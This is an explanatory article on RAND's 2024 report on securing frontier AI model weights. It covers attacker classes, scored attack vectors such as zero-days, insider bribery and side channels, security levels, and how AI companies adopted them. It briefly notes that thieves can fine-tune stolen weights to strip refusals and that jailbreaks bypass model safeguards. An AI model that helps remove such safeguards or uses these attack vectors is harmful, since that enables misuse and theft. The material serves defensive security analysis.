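# RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" (2024): its estimates of who could steal frontier AI models, and how they were used

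## How the report classed attackers and scored their chances

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US nonprofit policy research organization, is a report on how AI companies can protect their most advanced models from theft. The report sorts possible thieves into five numbered classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to stealing a model, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each one. It also describes five security levels, each of which should stop the attacker class of the same number. AI companies and governments later used these terms in their own security plans.

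### Why the authors chose weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model computes its answers from the user's text and these numbers, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can't see how people use a stolen copy or cut off their access. In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, added that a thief can also train the model a little further to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

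Nevo and colleagues consider only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models at the time of their development. Their first reason for focusing on weights is that a thief who steals them avoids almost all the cost of developing the model. They cite estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

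The report's second reason is that weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so they are harder to copy unnoticed, and most of the staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. The architecture, the design of how a model's parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more employees have to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

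RAND published a study of the techniques and know-how behind AI models in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) argues that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Weights are still useful to a much wider range of attackers, because a training method is worth little to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

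"Securing AI Model Weights" (2024) also does not cover tampering with a model, misuse of a company's own online service, or models that developers publish openly. Two well-known models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, had already leaked by then. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither was the kind of case the report was about, since both companies had been handing out the weights fairly freely.

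### Interviews, workshops and a "center of mass"

The team published an interim report in 2023. It identified about 40 attack vectors, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final version came out in 2024, and RAND announced it on May 30 in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*.

Interviews with 32 experts were a primary source. By the authors' breakdown these were:

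- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialize in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had earlier worked at frontier AI organizations
- 2 specialists in insider threats, meaning people who misuse the access their employer gave them

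In their conclusion, the authors put the total at 31 without explaining the difference. More than half of the group worked or had worked at the kind of organization under study. Only six came from government security work, where people are most likely to have seen secret state operations firsthand.

In addition to the interviews, the team reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage. For each proposed attack vector, they looked for a case where someone had used it successfully against a real system. They could still include a vector without a public case if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several said there were real cases that weren't public.

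Experts first estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each attacker class. The team then circulated tentative scores for comment and finally held workshops where the experts could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or in words, so Nevo and colleagues call the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion and warn that they are not mathematical averages. Each cell of the score table holds a single number, with no range and no count of the experts behind it, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a score or it was a compromise between opposing views.

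RAND also overruled experts whose claims contradicted the evidence. The report's example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that has carried it out several times. The rule is sensible, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them. One documented attack can disprove a claim that an attack is infeasible, but because attackers hide their work, a lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that they can't do it.

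### The five attacker classes

The authors call their classes "operational capacity" categories, abbreviated OC1 to OC5. Each covers operations up to roughly the size given here.

| Class | Authors' title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
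| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
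| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes rank operations, so one actor can appear in several of them. A skilled hacker who tries the same attack on thousands of websites to see where it works is running an OC1 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC4 is the highest class most countries can reach, but is routine for the most capable few. He compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations reach OC5. As public evidence of scale, they cite press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

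Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, and the boundaries are thresholds on a continuum. OC3 is unusual because it combines criminal gangs with employees. An insider may have little money and no hacking skill but already has access to the building. "Securing AI Model Weights" groups the two because guarding robustly against either takes a comparable investment, even though the particular measures only partly overlap. The definitions count human staff and working time, so it is unclear which class would cover an attack carried out mostly by an AI system.

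RAND has kept the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted all five definitions in 2026 without changing the figures.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

"Securing AI Model Weights" defines an attack vector as one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. Many vectors do not involve hacking. The report divides them into nine categories, shown here with one vector from each and its scores for the five classes of attacker.

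| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that has a patch the target never installed | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as deceptive emails to staff | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Deliberate backdoors in algorithms or products | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
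| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding extra, less secure copies of the data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Distillation: training a new model to imitate the target's outputs | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
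| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

Some of these attacks need only a $180 USB cable, which anyone can buy, with a hidden wireless transmitter that gives remote control of the computer it plugs into. Others exploit ordinary neglect, such as failing to install updates. Intruders at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

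### What a score means

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

Each estimate is the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to the lowest of the five security levels. The chance should therefore be lower for an AI company with better defenses. Where an attack vector consists of beating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the target has that defense.

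The report counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if it does not end in theft. Breaking into an office computer counts if it opens a path to the weights, even if several obstacles remain, but not if it leads nowhere. The estimated chance of success also depends on whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying. An armed raid scores low for most classes of attacker partly because few would attempt one.

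"Securing AI Model Weights" is less clear about which member of a class each score represents. In the note under the table, it is an arbitrary actor from the class. In the longer explanation, it is whichever actor in the class is most capable of that particular attack. The difference matters most for OC3. If the scores represent the most capable actor, the OC3 column combines the best gangs' scores for hacking with employees' scores for any attack that depends on inside access, and no single attacker has that combination.

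### A worked example

A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community knows about yet, so no patch exists. The scores for finding and exploiting individual zero-days are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for OC1 through OC5.

Prices that Nevo and colleagues cite elsewhere in the report fit this pattern. A zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC1 operation cannot afford even the cheapest. An OC2 operation could buy one only by spending its entire budget, though its single hacker might get lucky and find one. An OC3 operation has ten professionals to search and up to $1 million to spend, which is more than many zero-days cost. States can employ whole teams to search for zero-days.

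"Securing AI Model Weights" lists bulk access to zero-days as a separate vector, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. China, for instance, could get such access because it requires researchers to report new flaws to the state before they inform the vendor. The number of flaws matters because a few independent layers of protection may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty.

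A score for one attempt can mislead when there are many, as "Securing AI Model Weights" warns. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the middle of the band for a score of 1, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so at least one succeeds about 65 percent of the time. A score of 1 covers everything from practically zero to 20 percent, so two attacks with that score can pose very different risks to a company that faces frequent attempts. Over ten independent attempts, a 1 percent chance grows to about 10 percent and a 20 percent chance to about 89 percent.

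An attack that requires several steps is less likely to succeed than any one of them. Suppose a thief must break into an employee's computer, move from there to the servers that hold the weights, and get the file out unnoticed. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, the middle of the band for a score of 4, the chance of completing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the theft would probably fail even though each step has a high score.

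Both calculations assume independence, which is rare in real attacks. A failed attempt may alert the defender, or may fail for a reason that will also stop the next one, and in either case repetition helps less than calculated. A team skilled enough for the first step of a chain is probably good at the second. The scores already allow for whether an attacker can carry out the attacks that must come first, so multiplying them counts some of the difficulty twice. The scores are safer for comparing attackers and vectors than for calculating the probability of a theft.

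Nevo used the same arithmetic for insiders. He asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a company where 50 employees can read the weights, and each has a 98 percent chance of not stealing them. The chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third.

### Where the classes pull apart

Counting scores across all 38 vectors shows how much each class can do.

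| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors scoring 4 or 5 (over 60 percent) | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Vectors scoring 1 (up to 20 percent) | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The number of attack vectors likely to succeed rises most between OC2 and OC3 and between OC4 and OC5. A lone professional (OC2) is likely to succeed only with social engineering and with flaws the target forgot to patch. A gang or an insider (OC3) is also likely to succeed with zero-days, supply chain attacks, bribery and extortion. A standard state operation (OC4) adds just five vectors, including wiretaps and zero-days in bulk. OC5 adds eleven, six of which involve physical entry or human agents, such as getting a spy hired. These are counts of options, and an attacker needs only one to work.

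Nevo and colleagues draw particular attention to eight vectors that they consider likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states. They treat any score above 1 as feasible, so an attack with a 25 percent chance of success qualifies. Their table in fact has nine vectors that score 1 for all three lower classes:

- deliberate backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction, which means reconstructing weights from a model's responses
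- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as power use
- evading physical access controls
- defeating physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- placing a candidate in a job at the company
- using leverage over the organization

Military takeover also scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5. Leaving it out gives eight vectors. But under the report's wording, a score above 1 for either OC4 or OC5 is enough, so all nine qualify. The summary of "Securing AI Model Weights" instead gives "about a dozen" vectors that only states could use, without explaining the count. A looser threshold comes close to that figure, with eleven vectors scoring 2 or less for OC3 and 4 or more for OC5. The discrepancy is small, but which vectors count as state-only depends on the threshold.

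### Disagreement, and reasons the scores may be too low

The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, and about the three lowest classes of attacker. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the security industry sees tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year. The experts disagreed more about physical intrusion, human agents, supply chains and access to isolated networks, and especially about side-channel attacks and zero-days in bulk. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were, and they broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

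Some experts told the team that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable governments, while others said no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first view. He considers the second overstated because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. That still leaves a wide range of plausible views, and the OC4 and OC5 columns, which the case for costly defenses depends on, are the least certain part of the table.

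Nevo and colleagues suspect that their estimates are too low. Not all attacks become public, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States may also have methods that outsiders haven't thought of. Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking encryption. Researchers made it public in the late 1980s, but IBM later disclosed that it had known of the technique since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the National Security Agency.

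Common ways of pricing an attack add to the problem by ignoring reuse. A state that already owns a flaw in a web browser can use it again at little extra cost. An analyst who counts the full cost of buying or developing the flaw, say $500,000, against a single target might therefore underestimate how many attackers would use it.

The authors marked seven attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, plus social engineering and password cracking. Most of their analysis of states assumes that a foreign government wants to steal the weights in secret. They write that a company would find its weights significantly harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its powers against it at home.

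## The five security levels and what the report said about timing

Each of the five security levels is defined by the kind of operation a system can likely thwart, such as an OC3 operation at SL3. For each level, Nevo and colleagues also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures they estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. The lists contain 167 measures in total, and each level includes everything required at the levels below.

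| Level | Attacks it should stop | What the benchmark adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Basic good practice | None required |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | The same practice applied everywhere, with weights kept only on servers | None required |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Insider controls and restricted interfaces to the weights | 2 |
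| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Hardware-enforced limits and confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top states (OC5) | Full network isolation | 8 |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

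"Securing AI Model Weights" says the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard", and the later SL5 Standard is a separate document. A company can use the benchmarks to see where it falls short of what experts expect, but its security team may reach the same result by other means. A company could also adopt a whole list of benchmarks and still fail. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that one badly written line of code can undo the security of an entire system.

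### SL1 to SL3: from good habits to insider controls

A company gets much of SL1 by using mainstream cloud services. Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, the IT team installs updates within about two weeks, and the security team may be one person. Most SL2 measures are also familiar, but the company must apply them without gaps. It keeps weights off laptops, hires an accredited outside firm to test its defenses, and has qualified people on call around the clock. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

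At SL3, staff can no longer open the weights on an ordinary work computer and copy them. RAND (2024) offers three ways to let them keep working:

- They run only code that the security team has checked, such as a program that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- They run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data comes out.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

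The benchmark allows 100 people to use the output-limited server and 50 to use the isolated network. Only 20 may copy the weights. The company also runs background checks on all employees, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

Output limits work because the file is so large. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. But RAND's example figures conflict for a model of that size. It suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes, but also giving allowances to as many as 50 accounts, which together could extract 600 gigabytes a year.

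A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored less precisely, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. If a tenth were enough, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could get a usable copy of the one-terabyte model in two months.

### SL4: hardware limits and confidential computing

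From SL4 on, the company does not rely on software alone for its most critical protections. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup and limits output with hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. RAND gives an example limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year but says the right figure needs more research.

The limit applies to every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of text a day, or 12.5 gigabytes. If one setup with a one-terabyte model produced all that text, it would reach its annual limit of 50 gigabytes in four days. To stay within the limit, OpenAI would have had to spread the traffic over more than 90 separate setups.

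Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder can then steal them. With confidential computing, a protected part of the hardware holds the decryption key and runs only approved code. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area, computes the model's answer and releases only that answer.

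Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the first graphics processor (the type of chip that runs most large AI models) to support confidential computing had only recently come out and wasn't ready for wide use. Its designers had not tried to protect it against physical attacks. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a thief copies a model's behavior using only its answers.

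SL4 also changes how the company is run. The company needs a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions, and it has to vet its investors in case one of them uses their influence to weaken security.

### SL5: full isolation

At SL5, training and much of the research move to a network with no outside connection. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the network in any form. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works with the system alone. If staff lose an encryption key, they permanently lose the data it protects, because there is no recovery system that could give attackers another way in.

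Because a company can't serve the public from an isolated network, RAND proposes a sealed device that stores the weights and lets out only answers. The idea is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. RAND knew of no working version for AI and left open questions such as how many devices could share one model's weights.

### Why the number of layers doubles

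A layer of defense is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely broken all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND requires more layers at higher levels because states have many zero-days, but it gives no calculation for choosing two, four and eight layers.

For example, if an attacker has a 50 percent chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and less than half a percent with eight. For a state with a 90 percent chance at each layer, those chances are 81, 66 and 43 percent. Even with eight layers, the company would have only a slightly better than even chance of stopping the attack, assuming that breaking one layer does not help with the next.

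### How the scores set the levels

The feasibility scores determine the security level at which most defenses start. A defense against a given attack vector starts at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector.

Side-channel attacks exploit the physical traces of computing. In one well-known case, a chip used different amounts of electricity for multiplying and for squaring numbers, so anyone who measured its power use could work out the encryption key. Side-channel attacks score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for the five classes, so under the rule, defenses should begin at SL4.

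At SL4, the company keeps the hardware that holds the weights away from windows, thin shared walls and untrusted devices. At SL5, it adds random noise and delays to outside connections so that an eavesdropper learns less from them. SL3 stops the company from keeping weights on a machine that it shares with other organizations, which helps because shared cloud machines are a common source of such leaks. Otherwise, an SL3 system has no specific protection against them, even though a score of 1 leaves criminals and insiders with up to a 20 percent chance of success.

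The rule does not explain every placement. Model extraction has the same five scores, but the SL3 benchmark already includes a limit on how fast each account can query a model, so that reconstructing the weights would take months. Nevo and colleagues adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation and say they followed no strict formula.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their differences over SL3 were mostly about details. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 because they held opposing views of state attackers. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the extra money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted, and if the second is right, SL5 is unachievable at any price. The two levels are therefore worth their cost only if the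 truth lies in between, as Nevo believes.

The experts also split on how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number was cut, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The restricted interfaces are the report's way around this dispute, because they let more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

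The authors describe a "heated debate" over limits on output. Supporters thought the limits would prevent theft without much harm to legitimate use, while opponents thought they would do severe harm and still not work. The ChatGPT figures suggest that the opponents had a point about harm to legitimate use, at least for a popular public service.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing and the need for sound, modern security infrastructure. In general, they agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones mattered most. That makes the benchmarks less useful to a company that can't afford every measure.

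### Who could have stolen weights in 2024

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024 that capable companies could usually detect and stop OC1 and OC2 attacks, which left gangs, insiders and states. He would not discuss individual companies, but said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the AI companies he thought took security most seriously. AI companies in general had not yet fully moved their weights into central, monitored storage. He also called the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure". The documentation for some widely used tools warned against using them where security mattered.

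His account fits an estimate Lisa Thiergart gave in the talk *Security*, after the RAND report came out. Thiergart thought most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, as companies do not publish their levels.

In February 2025, Lahav and Nevo gave policymakers a simpler version of the scale in *The AI Security Landscape*. SL3 meant roughly that a company was secure against everyone except states, and it would need SL5 to be secure against China. This version leaves out SL4, which should already stop most routine operations by a state like China.

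### What the authors said about time

The scores in "Securing AI Model Weights" estimate what one operation could have achieved in 2024, not when someone will steal a frontier model, so a year without a known theft does not refute them. A theft might also go undetected. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, notes that a skilled thief can copy weights without altering the original file.

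The authors did make five statements that involve time.

| Statement in 2024 | When it can be checked |
|---|---|
| Most of the urgent measures are feasible "within about a year" if companies give them priority | From mid-2025 |
| No one can currently protect models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers | Applies to 2024 only |
| The missing measures may take significant time, for example five years | About 2029, or earlier if they are ready sooner |
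| SL5 is "currently not possible" | Applies to 2024; a working SL5 system would show that this had changed |
| Seven attack vectors could change very rapidly | At any time, by asking experts for new scores |

The one-year estimate covers most of a list of eight urgent measures. These include storing weights centrally, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to attempt realistic break-ins. "Securing AI Model Weights" describes confidential computing as harder than the rest. A year was plausible for the others, since Lahav and Nevo told Techstrong AI that 80 to 90 percent of the necessary measures were already well known. But Nevo said in February 2025, about nine months after publication, that companies had not sufficiently addressed many of the problems in the report. The estimate was conditional on companies making the work a priority, so the only evidence against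 it would be a company that tried hard and still needed much longer.

The authors gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and install protection against the most capable attackers, and they doubted that anyone would start without being pushed. SecurityWeek reported that the measures "could take five years to implement", which is close but leaves out that the number was only an example. The year 2029 comes from adding five to 2024 and is neither a deadline nor a forecast that models will be safe by then.

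The report's summary says without qualification that it was not feasible to protect models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers. The chapter on security levels says only that it was not feasible with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods. The chapter's claim is easier to defend, because the authors deliberately left measures that needed new scientific research out of the SL5 benchmark. The missing work was mostly engineering, and they expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

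RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) reports that by July 2026 RAND had advised the US government and frontier AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by even the most capable states. This suggests that RAND thinks such data centers are possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has built one.

Even a finished SL5 system would be hard to test, because no hired team can match a billion-dollar state operation. Nevo proposes giving the testers advantages that stand in for what a state could obtain. They might start with stolen passwords and the system's design, plus a few "cards" that let them pass a defense as if they had a zero-day for it. If they reach the weights, the company can't object that a real attacker would have lacked these advantages.

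The warning about the seven fast-changing vectors is the hardest to prove wrong, because it includes no date and no prediction of whether the attacks will become easier or harder.

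## How AI companies and governments took up the levels, 2024 to 2026

When RAND announced "Securing AI Model Weights" in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published plans for handling dangerous AI capabilities. The nonprofit METR, which proposed such plans in 2023, calls them frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. In a typical policy, the company names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out the protection a model needs once it has that capability. RAND's levels provided a ready-made scale for protection against theft, and the three companies used it in quite different ways.

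### Google DeepMind: RAND's goals without its benchmarks

Google DeepMind dates the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to May 17, 2024, thirteen days before RAND's announcement. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommended a security level for each capability that could lead to severe harm. The recommendations below come from version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April 2026.

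| What the model can do | Level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | These people are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of OC3 groups |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defenses could limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
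| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would be slower, and society has other defenses |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | A thief could build more powerful models, though the weights are only part of the system that produces the speedup |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models |

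No capability in Google DeepMind's framework calls for SL5. The company added "Level 2+" to RAND's levels. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, explains that earlier versions recommended SL2 for misuse risks. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, including a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and test attacks that imitate skilled groups. RAND classes these attackers as OC3 and sets SL3 as the level for stopping them, so Google DeepMind is trying to counter them with less than SL3.

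The reasoning for weapons is incomplete because the people who would misuse the model need not be the ones who steal it. A criminal gang could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a buyer would need no hacking skill. Google DeepMind itself warns that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

Google DeepMind says in a footnote that it adopted RAND's security goals but not its benchmarks, and quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. This is a fair reading of RAND, but it makes the levels hard for outsiders to check. For level 4, the framework lists measures the level "may include", such as isolating the weights, strengthening data centers and reducing the number of ways in.

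Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level than it recommends, for example if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company used that rule, none would have to raise its security first. Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations work only if the whole field follows them, because a thief who can't get one company's model can steal a similar one from another. The GovAI staff member welcomed level 2+ but thought external accountability was still weak. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts would take part, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

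### Anthropic: ASL-3 and the insider exception

Anthropic introduced its own numbered scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), in September 2023, before RAND published its scale. ASLs cover misuse of a model as well as theft, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3, though the two overlap on security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, lists RAND's report among the guidance that the company should follow "where appropriate" to meet the ASL-3 security standard. The policy also names the attackers that the standard should and should not cover.

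| Attacker | RAND's OC3 | ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hacking groups | Included | In scope |
| Terrorists, hacktivists and corporate espionage teams | Included if the operation is no larger than OC3 | In scope |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Included | In scope |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | Included | Out of scope |
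| State programs using broad, untargeted methods | Depends on the size of the operation | In scope |
| State programs that target Anthropic specifically | Mostly OC4 or OC5 | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new zero-day attacks | Probably above OC3 | Out of scope |

The main difference concerns employees. Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access, not skill, so a researcher with no hacking experience can qualify. Much of RAND's SL3 benchmark is about defending against these insiders.

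Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exception the same month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Anthropic explains that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It adds that only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights.

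The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, since a working jailbreak can spread to many users in a day. The point about numbers is weaker, because even if few employees could publish the weights, one who did would give everyone an unguarded model. Nevo's example of a company with 50 such employees also showed how quickly small individual risks add up.

Whether Anthropic meets its own standard depends partly on how the standard is read. The policy requires the company to document how models meet the standard when they run on a partner's computers. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, but the footnote on insiders is unclear on whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Many of those staff may have physical access to the machines. If they count, the exception for insiders could cover those with access to the weights. If they don't, Anthropic has to show that its defenses would hold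 against a rogue group inside a partner company, which is much harder.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. They had to consider independent tests, and they shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outsiders could read the list of attackers but could not test whether the defenses would stop them.

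### OpenAI: controls without a level

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

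AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's appendix on security controls is mostly principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust". It also said OpenAI had not explained how much evidence would show that its safeguards against misaligned models were sufficient. The first complaint applies to Google DeepMind too, since outsiders learn little from a goal such as level 4 unless they know which measures the company has put in place.

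OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, gives more detail. It describes encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and employee screening. Several of these measures resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark, but the document does not mention any RAND level or specify which attackers the measures should stop. It relies instead on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and on SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors check whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Neither requires a company to show that it could resist an attack by a state.

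OpenAI was still changing its rules late in 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn those practices into rules.

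### Anthropic's version 3.0

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had not yet written the detailed requirements for ASL-4.

Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

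Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to rule out danger and too little to prove it.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so government help was slow to arrive.
- Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place.

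Anthropic cited the RAND report under the last of these, using SL5 to illustrate the scale of the problem. It quoted RAND's statements that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. The insider exception of May 2025 had arguably already made one standard easier to meet. Still, it is better that Anthropic retreated openly, because outsiders can see how far its plans fall short of its own recommendations.

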